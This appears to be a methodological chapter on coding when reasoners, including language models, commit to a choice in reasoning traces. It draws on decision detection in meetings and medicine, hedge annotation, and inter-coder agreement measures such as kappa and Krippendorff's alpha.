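| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 3,025 | 87.6% (4.7) | 9.3% (11.2) | 3.1% (16.7) |

In 84 to 89 percent of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but it proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. The number of proposals varied widely. For Olmo's traces with one answer, the standard deviation was 6.5 proposals, partly because the benchmarks differ so much.

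These figures probably understate how often the models considered another answer. The table leaves out guesses, which don't count as proposals. Cheng and colleagues also kept only traces that reached a final answer within the length limit, and a model that keeps changing its answer may be more likely to exceed it. Every question in the benchmarks has a correct answer. A reasoner comparing hotels may switch more often, because no calculation can confirm the first choice.

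A typical trace contains several points that could count as the moment of commitment. A model might propose the same answer six times, with no other answer in between. A coder who marks the start of the last stretch in which the model holds that answer would choose the first proposal or an earlier point, while a coder looking for the final announcement would probably choose the sixth. Both would report the same answer, but they could disagree about whether most of the trace came before or after the commitment.

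A model's stated confidence is only a weak guide to which proposal is its last. Cheng and colleagues noticed that models usually sound more confident as they approach the end. But when they had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, the rating had a rank correlation of 0.15 with whether the proposal was the final one, and 0.22 within single traces. The highest possible value was a little under 0.6 in both cases, because final proposals are so much rarer than earlier ones. Some traces even end in resignation, with the model settling on an answer because it has already spent so much time on the problem.

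The word after a proposal is more informative. A word such as "Wait" or "But" followed at least half of the earlier proposals but at most about 2 percent of the final ones. Such a word is therefore strong evidence that the model has not finished, but its absence is much weaker evidence that the model has. In a trace with eight proposals, if such a word follows about half of the first seven, three or four of those seven lack one, and the last very likely does too.

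In one of the paper's examples, Olmo 3 32B worked on a competition problem whose answer is 107. In the original trace, it proposed 107, then raised the possibility that an Olympiad problem might have a smaller answer, and continued. The researchers then had it write the proposal again from the same preceding text while they shifted its internal activations in a direction associated with high confidence. This time it proposed 107, affirmed it and stopped. A coder who had read only the text before the proposal could not have known which proposal would be the last.

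Coders should therefore mark every leaning, settlement and announcement, along with the option it concerns. A program can then apply all four rules to the same labels. If a result holds under only one rule, the researcher can see this without recoding the traces.

### Coding with and without the ending

A coder who has read the whole hotel trace knows that the reasoner books the Cedar, so S5 looks like the decision and S6 to S10 look like a final check. A coder who has read only as far as S6 has just seen the reasoner decide to look at other hotels, and would have little reason to think the reasoner had already chosen.

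The first coder codes with hindsight. The second uses *prefix coding*, judging each unit from the text up to and including that unit. Prefix coding needs a "not yet" label. Without one, the coder would have to name a favourite after S3, when the reasoner has examined two hotels and both have failed.

Cheng and colleagues define an answer proposal by what a reader could expect at that point in the trace, as in prefix coding, but the language model they use to find proposals receives the whole trace. They also check the ends of traces by hand and make an exception there. If the last candidate is a hedged sentence, for example one that calls option A merely the closest of those available, they accept it because the model that wrote the trace does commit to that answer. Earlier in the trace, the same sentence might have been read as a guess.

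The exception suits their study, which needed a final proposal from every trace to compare with the earlier ones. It would distort a study of when reasoners make up their minds. Coders would treat the last proposal as decisive because they knew nothing came after it, so the same wording would get different labels depending on its position.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) sorts the steps of a model's reasoning into *no-guess*, *mid-guess* and *final-guess*. No-guess works like a "not yet" label. Whether a guess is mid or final depends on what the model does later, so a human coder who has read only the text so far could not reliably tell the two apart. Across three model families and four tasks, the paper finds that commitment typically follows a single step that sharply changes the probability of the final answer. This suggests that models often have a moment of commitment, but the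 evidence comes from probabilities, and the text of that step may not read like a decision.

The last-stretch rule also depends on F_n, which is unknown until the trace ends, but the coder can record each F_i without knowing the ending. The coder reads forwards once, notes the current favourite or "not yet" after every unit, and does not change earlier labels. A program applies the formula afterwards, so the ending does not affect the coder's judgement.

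For the hotel trace, the labels would be "not yet" from S1 to S4, "leaning towards the Cedar" from S5 to S10, "settled on the Cedar" at S11 and "announced the Cedar" at S12. These labels are enough to apply all four rules. The coder has to see the units in order, so the shuffling that van Someren and colleagues suggest for other codes won't work for commitment. It is better to code commitment in a separate pass, with software that hides the rest of the trace.

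Hindsight coding is still the right method when the researcher wants to find the sentences that led to a known decision. For example, someone who missed a meeting and wants to know why the team chose a design doesn't need to know when the team favored a different one.

### Decisions in meetings

In *What Decisions Have You Made*, Hsueh and Moore (2007) set out to detect decisions in recorded meetings automatically, using a method that involved hindsight from the start. They used 50 meetings from the AMI Meeting Corpus, in which four people play the members of a design team. The transcripts were already divided into about 37,400 *dialogue acts*, stretches of speech with a single function, such as making a suggestion.

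Annotators first wrote a summary of the decisions made in each meeting. Three other annotators then picked out about a tenth of the dialogue acts, choosing those that best summarised the whole meeting, and linked each one to any decision it supported. Hsueh and Moore chose this order because they found it difficult to judge whether a remark concerns a decision without knowing which decisions the group made. The annotators found about four decisions per meeting and linked 554 dialogue acts to at least one decision.

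Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.5 to 0.8 on *kappa*, a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. The exact moment of a decision remained uncertain. When Hsueh and Moore allowed their program to miss a labelled dialogue act by up to ten seconds, its F-score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of decisions found, rose from 0.62 to 0.70. In *Automatic Decision Detection in Meeting Speech*, a second paper from the same year, they widened the margin to 20 seconds. Studies of reasoning traces could allow a similar margin of one or two sentences, but in the hotel trace that would merge S11 with S12.

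*Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue* (Fernández, Frampton and colleagues, 2008) labels remarks by their role in the decision. An *issue* remark introduces the question, a *resolution* remark contains the decision the group adopts, and an *agreement* remark accepts it. The paper divides resolutions into proposals and restatements. In one example, a team is discussing whether a product needs a backup power source. Someone suggests that "maybe we could just go for the kinetic energy", others say "yeah", and a few turns later one of them sums up with "Okay, fully kinetic energy."

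The suggestion is as tentative as S5, but it counts as a resolution proposal because the group later adopted it. If the group had chosen batteries, the same words would have received no resolution label. Kappa for the four kinds of remark ranged from 0.63 for agreement to 0.73 for proposals. These figures come from only two meetings, coded by two of the paper's authors.

Fernández and colleagues then compared their labels with those of Hsueh and Moore for the same 17 meetings. The two teams had labelled similar numbers of remarks, about 40 and 30 per meeting, but only 12 percent of the remarks that Fernández and colleagues had labelled were also decision-related according to Hsueh and Moore. Kappa was negative, meaning that agreement was worse than chance. The overlap was about 32 percent for resolutions and only 1.5 percent for agreement remarks. Much of the difference comes from the definitions,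 since a "yeah" is unlikely to appear in a summary of a meeting. Fernández and colleagues add that the two teams also sometimes disagreed about where the group was making a decision.

Coders within each team had reached moderate to good agreement, so agreement among coders who share a codebook is little evidence that another codebook would lead to the same commitment points. Two studies of reasoning traces could have the same problem if one used the first-leaning rule and the other used the announcement rule.

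In the hotel trace, the requirements in S1 define the issue, S5 is a proposal and S12 is a restatement. Distinguishing these roles also helped automatic detection. With the same kinds of word features, a program that first identified the roles found the passages containing decisions with an F-score of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for one that treated every decision-related remark alike.

Agreement is harder to transfer from meetings to a single person's reasoning. Almost half of the decision-related remarks in the meetings were agreements, which show that people other than the proposer have accepted the idea. A single reasoner can only agree with their own earlier thoughts. In S11, for example, the reasoner confirms their own proposal from S5.

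Prefix coding has a parallel in meetings too. *Real-time decision detection in multi-party dialogue* (Frampton, Huang and colleagues, 2009) adapts the role-based approach to detect decisions while a meeting is still going on. Such a system must identify decisions without knowing whether the group will later change its mind.

### Decisions in medicine

A doctor's visit usually contains more than one decision. *What is a medical decision?* (Ofstad, Frich and colleagues, 2016) presents a coding scheme developed from 380 filmed consultations at a Norwegian hospital. It extends an older definition of a decision, "a verbal statement committing to a particular course of action", to include statements about the patient's health that carry weight because a medical expert makes them.

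They also agreed that a statement must have medical content to count as a medical decision. "We have to operate on you" counts, but an offer to order a train ticket home does not. The statement must also concern the patient's own situation, so "I think you got lung cancer due to smoking" counts, but a general remark that smoking is the most common cause of lung cancer does not.

After three rounds of trial coding and two revisions, four physicians coded five new videos. Their agreement was 0.79 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is similar to kappa but allows more than two coders. That is just under the usual threshold of 0.8, though five videos are a small test. *MedDec* (2024) applied the same ten categories to 451 written discharge summaries and reported a kappa of 0.74 between two annotators. This kappa is calculated word by word, so it also drops when annotators choose the same statement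 but disagree about where it begins or ends.

The requirement that a statement concern the case at hand applies directly to a single reasoner. "Refundable rooms are safer" would be general information, whereas "the Cedar works" is about one of the hotels on the menu. The wider definition of a decision applies less well. Ofstad and colleagues count "The X-ray looks fine" as a decision because the doctor has judged a test result. In a study of choice, this would be an evaluation, like S4 in the hotel trace. *Medical decisions in 372 hospital encounters* (Ofstad, 2015) used this broad definition and found an average of 13 decisions per visit, which is not comparable with a count of commitment points.

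A private train of thought has no counterpart to a doctor's authority, but one of the ten categories, *deferment*, is still useful there. It covers statements in which the doctor actively puts off a decision, such as "I think we'll wait and see for 4 weeks". In S6, "Let me look at the others too", the reasoner likewise puts off deciding on the Cedar. In prefix coding, a separate "deferred" label would distinguish S6 from S3, where the reasoner does not yet have a hotel to decide on. It would also show that the reasoner knew a choice was available after S5 and chose to keep searching.

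## Tentative and ambiguous statements

Two careful coders using the same codebook can disagree about S5 ("I could probably just go with the Cedar") and S8 ("The Elm might be an option if breakfast matters"). A coder who ignores the hedges would record a choice in S5 and a fifth hotel in S8, while one who takes them seriously would record neither. People and models produce many such sentences because they are still undecided while they reason.

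### Seven kinds of tentative statement

The table gives a rule for each kind of statement that coders tend to disagree about. Examples without a sentence number are invented variations on the hotel trace.

| Kind | Example | What it can count as | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged leaning | "I could probably just go with the Cedar." (S5) | a leaning | Code a settlement only if the same sentence also adopts the option. |
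| Hedged mention | "The Fir might be an option." | usually just a named option | Count it as considered only if the reasoner adds a fact or verdict that bears on the choice. |
| Question | "Is the Cedar refundable?" (S10) | a visit to an option, with an open evaluation | Leave the direction blank and code the answer where it appears. |
| Conditional | "The Elm might be an option if breakfast matters." (S8) | an evaluation, if the condition holds | Count it only if the task or the text so far establishes the condition. |
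| Supposition | "Suppose I took the Dogwood. I'd pay €8 more." | an option and an evaluation, never a leaning | Code the facts and ignore the imagined choice. |
| Re-check | "Let me make sure the Cedar is under €120." | a visit, but no new option or commitment | Keep the current favourite until the reasoner drops it. |
| Hedged closing | "None is perfect, but the Cedar is probably closest." | a leaning and an evaluation | Code the wording as usual and record separately that the trace ends here. |

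Researchers coding dialogue also separate raising an option from choosing it. *Annotation graphs as a framework for multidimensional linguistic data analysis* describes the codes used for the COCONUT dialogues. An *Open-Option* presents something the listener could do, an *Offer* is a possible commitment that depends on the listener's agreement, and a *Commit* is a commitment that doesn't depend on that agreement. A single reasoner has no listener, but S8 resembles an *Open-Option*. S5 is closer to an *Offer*, since the reasoner would apparently take the Cedar if nothing better turned up.

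Cheng and colleagues exclude hedged guesses, with one exception that other codebooks could copy. "Maybe the answer is X" counts as an answer proposal if it continues with "so I'll go with that", because the reasoner has adopted the guess. They also exclude any sentence that ends in a question mark or contains a clause such as "but let me make sure". Doubt in the next sentence does not disqualify a proposal.

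A list of hedging words cannot replace these rules. Cheng and colleagues accept "the total would be $90" as a neutral hypothetical, although "would" often signals doubt. *The CommitmentBank* (De Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) sorts words like "could" and "might" by whether they express uncertainty, ability, permission or what the circumstances allow. The "could" in S5 may only mean that the Cedar is available to book, so "probably" is the clearer hedge.

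Set phrases cause a similar problem. *Ebisu* (2026), a benchmark for Japanese finance, warns in its annotation rules that a conventional polite promise to make an effort doesn't by itself imply commitment. Some phrases in a model's trace may be just as routine. If a model writes "let me double-check" after nearly every result, the phrase is little evidence of doubt about any particular result.

Questions can contain facts. Jiang and de Marneffe point out in *Do You Know That Florence Is Packed with Visitors?* that we take someone who asks the title question to believe that Florence is packed, but not someone who asks "Do you think that Florence is packed with visitors?" A coder should therefore accept the price in "Did I notice that the Birch is €140?" as a fact about the Birch.

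An option that depends on a condition counts as considered only once the reasoner finds that the condition holds. If the reasoner had found at S9 that the request mentioned breakfast, the Elm would have become an option considered at S9. Coding it at S8 would rely on knowledge the reasoner had not yet expressed.

A statement can also be provisional without an obvious hedge. In the protocol that van Someren and colleagues reprint, Hamel's architect says "I'll just put tap" and writes the word down, but three segments later he sketches a water tub. The tap was probably a placeholder. Coding the firm wording as a settlement is still better, because the coder would otherwise have to guess which settlements will last.

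### How far readers agree about hedges

Finding a hedge is a different task from judging how much commitment remains. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010) describes a competition in which 23 teams built programs to find uncertain statements. In the biology articles, annotators marked the shortest phrase that expressed the hedge, then the longest stretch of the sentence it affected. Readers could treat anything outside that stretch as fact. The same approach works for "The Cedar is €110, so I could probably take it", where the hedge affects the leaning but not the price, so the price is still an ordinary evaluation.

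The best F-score for finding uncertain sentences was 86.4 out of 100 in the biology articles, but only 60.2 on Wikipedia, where the targets were vague or unsupported claims such as "Some people claim". Farkas and colleagues suggest that hedging in biology follows relatively simple patterns, while the Wikipedia cases are more diverse. Reasoning traces are informal and probably closer to Wikipedia. Identifying the exact text that a hedge affects was hard even in biology, with a best score of 57.3, though near misses earned no credit. These scores compare programs with the final human labels, so they don't measure how often two people would agree.

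*The CommitmentBank* gives a better idea of human disagreement. De Marneffe and colleagues collected 1,200 short passages from news, fiction and telephone conversations. Each ends with a sentence that puts a claim inside a negation, a question or a conditional, or after a word such as "might". At least eight people rated how certain each speaker was of the claim, from −3 (certain it is false) to +3 (certain it is true).

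In about two thirds of the 982 passages analysed, the raters disagreed on whether the speaker was committed to the claim at all. In about another third, they agreed on that but differed on the degree of commitment. All eight raters gave a negative score to a speaker who said "I don't know uh that I would ever want a cat", but the scores ranged from −1 to −3.

Another speaker hears that a man on steroids "ballooned out" when he stopped training, and replies "I didn't know it did that." Of twelve raters, five put the speaker's certainty at 0, four gave positive scores and three negative. The average is exactly 0, the same as if all twelve had chosen 0.

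Trained coders with a codebook should do better than these raters, who had only brief instructions. De Marneffe and colleagues also chose sentences in which commitment is hard to judge. But S8 in the hotel trace contains both "might" and "if", so its coder faces the same difficulty.

Coders who have a recording should listen to it as well as read the transcript, because a speaker's tone may show whether "I could go with the Cedar" is a decision or a passing thought. A model's written trace has no recording, so coders have only the text. *Multimodal Belief Prediction* (2024) compares certainty ratings from people who heard a sentence with ratings from people who only read it.

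### Hedged closings and the next sentence

The table's rule for hedged closings makes no exception for the last sentence of a trace. Cheng and colleagues do make this exception, which can bias a comparison of early and final commitments. The final group would include hedged sentences, while sentences with the same wording would be excluded from the early group. Final commitments would then look less confident relative to early ones than they really are.

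Coders can avoid the problem by recording the wording and the stopping point separately. They should also record whether the reasoner stopped or was cut off by a time or length limit, since "maybe the Cedar" doesn't become a decision just because the text ends there.

A coder could instead use the next sentence to judge whether a statement is a commitment, since the models that Cheng and colleagues studied often used a backtracking word after an earlier proposal but rarely after the final one. The backtracking words on their list are "Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm", "Alternatively", "Maybe" and "Another".

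The usefulness of this cue depends on the task. Olmo 3 32B followed 41 percent of its earlier proposals with a backtracking word on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and 77 percent on the AIME competition problems. The paper's counts imply that only about 16 percent of the proposals without such a word were final on GSM8K, and about 31 percent on AIME.

The list would also miss the change of direction in the hotel trace. After leaning towards one option in S5, the reasoner says "Let me look at the others too", which clearly reopens the search but contains none of the seven words.

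The main problem is hindsight, or coding a sentence by what follows it, and better wordlists would not solve it. Suppose the codebook counts S5 as a commitment unless the next sentence reopens the search. S6 reopens it, so S5 would not count, but the same words would count if the trace had ended there. Researchers using this rule could not study how often reasoners keep searching after committing, because it excludes many of those cases by definition. Labeling the leaning in S5 and the deferral in S6 separately avoids this.

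The wording of a proposal is worth recording because it can affect what a model does next. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues replaced final proposals very close to the end of the reasoning with hedged versions of the same answer. This raised the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model, and made the models 16 to 18 points less likely to stop soon afterwards. Part of the effect may come from changing the text at all, since a neutral replacement raised the probability of a backtracking word in Qwen 3 32B by about 10 points.

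### Four ways to record a doubtful case

A codebook can require coders to answer yes or no, have them grade the statement, let them answer "unclear", or keep every coder's label. The table applies each policy to three sentences of the hotel trace. The votes in the last row come from an imaginary panel of ten coders.

| Policy | S5: a commitment? | S8: an option considered? | S11: a commitment? |
|---|---|---|---|
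| Yes or no | no | no | yes |
| Graded code | 1, leaning | 1, named | 2, settled |
| "Unclear" allowed | unclear | unclear | yes |
| Every label kept | 4 yes, 6 no | 3 yes, 7 no | 8 yes, 2 no |

Requiring a yes-or-no code makes the data easy to count, but coders need a rule for borderline cases. Cheng and colleagues instruct their language model to leave out doubtful sentences. This suits their study because wrongly coding a sentence in the middle of a trace as a proposal does more harm than missing a real one. In a study of when reasoners first commit, however, leaving out a doubtful sentence can make the coded commitment point much later.

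A graded code preserves the difference between S5 and S11, and the analyst can convert it to a yes or no later. For commitment, 0 could mean no preference, 1 a leaning, 2 a settled choice and 3 an announced choice. For options, 0 could mean absent, 1 named and 2 examined. Describing each grade works better than asking coders "how committed" the reasoner is, because people differ on degree even when they agree on direction, as *The CommitmentBank* shows.

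Each sentence should be graded separately. *Ebisu* also lowers the grade for hedges, but it grades a whole answer by its strongest applicable signal. If a coder did this with the hotel trace, the booking in S12 would determine the grade and the hesitation in S5 would not be recorded.

A coder should use "unclear" only when the reasoner's meaning is ambiguous, as when someone writes "that one is fine" after discussing two hotels. A reasoner's doubt does not by itself make a sentence unclear. The reasoner in S5 is unsure, but a coder can be quite confident of that and label the sentence as a leaning. The scale in *The CommitmentBank* has a midpoint of zero for an uncertain speaker but no separate answer for an uncertain rater, so some zeros may reflect the rater's doubt.

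Keeping every label shows where coders disagree and by how much. In the imaginary panel, a majority vote would give the same results as the yes-or-no policy, but it would hide how much closer the vote was on S5 than on S11. De Marneffe and colleagues publish each participant's answers with the passages, so other researchers can check such cases. In the CoNLL-2010 data, a chief annotator resolved the differences between two linguists. This is useful for training a program but leaves only one label per sentence.

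Large panels are expensive, but two coders can only agree or disagree about a sentence. A reasonable compromise is to have two coders grade every sentence, ask several more to grade only the tentative ones, and keep all the labels. Measures of agreement can then show whether the codebook needs revision.

### Strict and lenient counts

Even with good labels, the analyst has to decide which tentative statements to count. A strict rule leaves them out and a lenient one includes them. The analyst has to make this choice separately for options and commitments, because counting tentative options and counting tentative commitments can shift a result in opposite directions.

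In the hotel trace, the commitment point is S5 under the lenient rule for commitments and S11 under the strict rule. Only the lenient rule for options counts the Elm. The table shows how many different hotels the reasoner examined up to the commitment point.

| | Lenient on commitments (S5) | Strict on commitments (S11) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient on options | 3 | 5 |
| Strict on options | 3 | 4 |

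With the cut at S5, the count is three: the Alder, the Birch and the Cedar. The Elm is excluded because it appears later. With the cut at S11, the Dogwood brings the count to four, and the Elm brings it to five if hedged mentions are included.

Applying both rules leniently gives three hotels, and applying both strictly gives four. Neither result shows that a mix of the two could give five, and readers may not expect the strict count to be higher. It is therefore better to report all four combinations, or at least to vary one rule at a time.

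Doubts about S11 don't matter here. A coder who read "the Cedar works" as only an evaluation would move the commitment point to S12, but the reasoner examines no other hotel in between.

Coders need to settle only S5 for the satisficing test, because with the cut at S11 the trace fails whether or not the Elm counts as an option. For a study of how many options people examine, they also need to settle S8.

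The same comparison works for a whole sample. Suppose 120 of 200 traces pass the test when leanings count as commitments, and only 70, all among those 120, pass when they don't. The study should then report that between 35 and 60 percent of the traces fit satisficing, depending on the rule. The 50 traces whose result changes should go to more coders.

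## Measuring agreement between coders

Sending doubtful traces to more coders only helps if the researcher can tell how far the coders agree. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a note about a program for coding text, Krippendorff explains that unreliable data make valid conclusions less likely, and that researchers who use them can't be sure what they are analysing. If coders disagree about S5 in the hotel trace, the label "satisficer" may depend more on the coder than on the reasoner.

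### From pilot traces to a fresh test

The coders begin with a pilot set, a small group of traces with many borderline cases. They read the codebook, code a few traces and compare their results. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, asked volunteers whether a model changes its strategy while solving a maths problem. The volunteers first practised on examples with immediate feedback. In one example the model switches from completing the square to factoring, which counts as a change of strategy. Another example shows no change because the model uses the quotient rule throughout.

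Next, each coder works through a second batch alone, without knowing what result the researcher hopes for. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro showed the traces in random order and hid the model's name, its stage of training and whether its answer was correct.

The researcher computes agreement before the coders discuss anything, and keeps the original labels. Once the coders have talked, one usually gives way to the other, so later agreement mostly reflects the conversation.

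The discussion should establish why the coders disagreed. If one coder overlooked S7, no new rule will help. If they read the same rule differently, the codebook needs a clearer example. If the sentence itself is ambiguous, neither coder has made a mistake.

After revising the codebook, the researcher tests it on fresh traces, because the coders remember how they settled the old ones and agreement on those would partly measure memory. *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua* (Krippendorff, 2014) also requires the test data to be diverse enough to represent the data in question. If every test trace ended at the first acceptable hotel, high agreement would be little evidence that coders can agree on traces with several changes of mind.

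If agreement is still too low, the researcher revises the codebook again and draws another batch. The published study should report every round, because a researcher who keeps drawing batches until one passes may only have found an easy batch.

### Labels on sentences

The usual statistic for sentence labels is Cohen's kappa. Let P_o be the share of sentences on which two coders agree. Let P_e be the share on which they would agree by chance if each used every code as often as they actually did, but on random sentences. Then

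κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

Here D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same unit, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. With two coders and a yes-or-no code, the two statistics are usually almost the same. Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, it applies wherever two or more methods of generating data are used on the same objects, so one of the coders could be a program.

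Alpha can also give some disagreements more weight than others. On the commitment scale from 0 (no preference) to 3 (announced), the researcher can weight each disagreement by the squared difference between the two grades. A disagreement between "leaning" and "settled" then has a weight of 1, while one between "no preference" and "announced" has a weight of 9.

Each code needs its own agreement figure. Two coders may agree on which hotel a sentence is about but disagree on whether the reasoner rejected it, and an average over both codes would hide that disagreement. When a sentence can have several labels, the researcher can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

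### When the code is rare

Raw agreement is misleading because most sentences in a trace are not commitments. Suppose two coders read 200 sentences and each marks six as commitments, with three in common. They agree on 194 sentences, or 97%, even though each coder marked only half of the commitments the other did.

| | Coder 2: commitment | Coder 2: no commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: commitment | 3 | 3 |
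| Coder 1: no commitment | 3 | 191 |

They agree on 194 of the 200 sentences, or 97 percent. But each of them says "no" 97 percent of the time, so they would often agree by chance:

P_e = 0.03² + 0.97² = 0.942

κ = (0.970 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) ≈ 0.48

Alpha is 0.49. If the second coder had marked nothing, raw agreement would still be 97 percent, but kappa would be 0.

A third figure, *positive agreement*, leaves out sentences that neither coder marked. It is twice the number of shared commitments divided by the total number of marks, here 6/12 = 0.50. When one coder marks a commitment, there is a 50% chance that the other has marked it too. This is the easiest of the three figures to interpret, and a study of commitment should report it alongside kappa.

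All these figures depend on very few sentences. If the coders had shared four commitments instead of three, kappa would have been 0.66, and if they had shared two, it would have been 0.31. When each trace has only one commitment, coding more sentences from the same traces would not help much, so the test needs more traces. To calculate a margin of error, the researcher should resample whole traces, since sentences from the same trace are not independent.

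d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro provide a real example. They had GPT-4o look for changes of strategy in 500 traces from each of four training stages, using five differently worded instructions. On average, any two versions of the instructions gave the same label to 98 or 99 percent of the traces, but kappa was between 0.66 and 0.77. Together these figures imply that GPT-4o found a change in only about 2 or 3 percent of the traces. Even with 500 traces, the 95 percent interval for the lowest kappa ran from 0.51 to 0.78.

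### Options, sequences and graphs

Kappa measures agreement on sentence labels, but coders also produce lists of options, search sequences, graphs and commitment points. The table gives a measure for each of these and its result for two possible codings of the hotel trace.

| Output | Measure | Where the two codings differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | Set overlap | whether the Elm counts | 0.80 |
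| Search sequence | Edit distance, divided by the longer length | whether the Elm counts | 0.17 |
| Search graph | Graph edit distance, divided by the size of both graphs | where the second visit to the Cedar starts from | 0.09 |
| Commitment point | Distance in sentences | S5 or S11 | 6 |

Set overlap is the number of options on both coders' lists divided by the number on at least one of them. Suppose one coder records the hotels, by initial, as A-B-C-D-C, and the other, who also counts the Elm, records A-B-C-D-E-C. Four of the five hotels are on both lists, so the overlap is 0.8.

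Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. Inserting the E is enough here, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence, six, gives about 0.17, where 0 would mean the sequences are identical.

Suppose a third coder overlooks the Dogwood and records only A-B-C, which makes the reasoner look like a satisficer. The overlap with A-B-C-D-C is 0.75, hardly worse than before. The edit distance is 2, or 0.40 of the longer sequence's length, which reflects the seriousness of the mistake much better.

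Neither measure corrects for chance agreement. If two coders each list four hotels at random from a menu of six, their overlap will average 0.52, so an overlap of 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. The researcher can estimate a chance level by comparing one coder's sequence for each trace with the other coder's sequence for a different trace, and then apply the formula for alpha. If the average distance were 0.17 for sequences from the same trace and 0.60 for sequences from different traces, the corrected agreement would be 1 − 0.17/0.60, or about 0.72. When most reasoners go down the menu in order, even sequences from different traces look alike, and the correction becomes much stricter.

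Graph edit distance counts the nodes and links that must be added, removed or relabelled to turn one graph into the other. The simplified graph of the hotel trace has six nodes and five links, with the second visit to the Cedar attached to the first. Another coder might attach it to the Dogwood because the reasoner had just looked there. Turning one graph into the other then takes two edits, removing one link and adding another. Dividing by the total number of nodes and links in both graphs gives 2/22, or 0.09.

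These two coders' search sequences are identical, so the graph measure picks up a disagreement that edit distance would miss. But it doesn't show how much the disagreement matters. Adding the Elm to the graph also takes two changes, one node and one link, and gives nearly the same score. Finding the smallest number of changes can take a computer a very long time for large graphs. It is much easier when each node has a hotel name and a sentence number, because most nodes can then be paired directly.

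### Commitment points

Kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement. The 200 sentences in the earlier example might come from six traces of about 33 sentences, with one commitment in each. If the coders choose the same sentence in three traces, kappa is 0.48 whether their choices in the other three are one sentence apart or twenty.

The number of sentences between two coders' commitment points distinguishes near misses from large disagreements. The average distance isn't enough, because across ten traces it is 0.6 sentences both when the coders differ by six sentences in one trace and match exactly in the rest, and when they differ by one sentence in six traces and match in the rest. It is better to report the share of exact matches, the share within one sentence, and the largest gaps. Traces where only one coder found a commitment have no distance, so they need a separate count.

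A small distance between the coders' commitment points can still change the result. Moving the point from S6 to S7 adds the Dogwood to the search, although moving it from S11 to S12 adds no hotel. The researcher should therefore also run the satisficing test on each coder's labels separately and report how many traces change from pass to fail.

### Boundaries that coders draw themselves

If a program divides the traces into sentences, every coder works with the same boundaries. Coders who mark their own stretches of text, such as episodes or the part of a sentence that a hedge affects, can disagree about where a unit begins as well as how to classify it. Krippendorff traces the problem back to Guetzkow, who in 1950 measured only whether two observers found the same number of units, so two coders who each found ten units in different places could still score well.

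Krippendorff's *unitizing alpha* compares the positions of units along the text. When two units overlap, the parts outside the overlap count as disagreement. The overlap itself also counts if the coders gave it different codes. To find the disagreement expected by chance, the calculation pairs all units with each other, regardless of their position in the text. Alpha is again 1 − D_o/D_e.

In Krippendorff's worked example, two observers mark nine units between them, using codes from 1 to 5. Agreement is 0.488, or 0.515 if only the units' positions count. These figures are so close that the observers' main problem must be finding the units, and defining the codes more clearly would help little. Treating the codes as numbers on a scale raises agreement to 0.616, because some of the mismatched codes are adjacent.

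A second family of coefficients adds up the length of text that has the same code. For the same two observers, the overall figure is 0.343. Another coefficient in this family counts only the text that both observers marked, which is 60 of 152 units of length (about 39 percent), and gives 0.459 for unordered codes and 0.744 for codes on a scale. The same pair of codings can therefore score from 0.34 to 0.74, so a study that reports "unitizing alpha" has to specify which version it used.

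The two families also differ in what they count as one unit. Suppose one coder marks the architect's remarks about splashing water as five evaluations and another marks them as a single long one. The second family would show no observed disagreement, because both coders gave the same text the same code. The first family would show disagreement, so it is better when the study counts evaluations.

Older results need some care because the first printing of the third edition of Krippendorff's textbook *Content Analysis* contained a simpler coefficient, which he withdrew after French researchers found that it was insensitive to some differences. *On the reliability of unitizing textual continua* (Krippendorff, Mathet and Bouvry, 2016) describes the newer coefficients in more detail.

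*Gamma*, developed by Yann Mathet and colleagues, instead begins by pairing one coder's units with the other's, leaving a unit unpaired if nothing matches well. It then compares the remaining differences in position and code with those expected by chance. This is useful when researchers need to know whether two coders have found the same evaluation, even if they disagree by a few words about where it starts. *Inter Coder Agreement Measures* offers software for both gamma and the unitizing alphas.

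### Two studies of reasoning traces

*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on inferences where formal logic and everyday judgement can differ. In standard formal logic, for example, "you ought to recycle the bottle" implies "you ought to recycle the bottle or incinerate it at home", an inference few people would accept.

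To study how the models reasoned, two annotators independently read 34 traces from each of two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason and one not. They labelled each trace as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed. They also answered three yes-or-no questions about whether it explicitly contained logical expressions, everyday interpretation or uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues later used these answers to give each trace a second label by rule. For example, they labelled a trace formal if it had only logical signals, and a conflict if it had both logical and everyday signals.

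| Kappa | One overall label | Label built from separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Non-reasoning model | 0.15 | 0.19 |

The figures 0.29 and 0.48 come from two ways of labelling the same 34 traces from the reasoning model, so they do not show a difference between the two kinds of model.

Most disagreements over the original label were between formal and mixed. The annotators often saw the same signals in the reasoning model's text but weighed them differently. The choice can be hard. For example, the non-reasoning model's trace for the recycling problem contains both an argument that burning plastic is harmful and a mention of the logical rule that makes the inference valid. One annotator labeled the trace everyday and the other mixed.

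For the non-reasoning model, asking separate questions hardly improved agreement. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that its signals are more implicit, so the annotators disagree about what is in the text. That is plausible, but the samples are small. If chance agreement was about a third, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.13. The researchers also tried the new labels on the same traces that had suggested the problem, so the improvement still needs to be tested on new traces.

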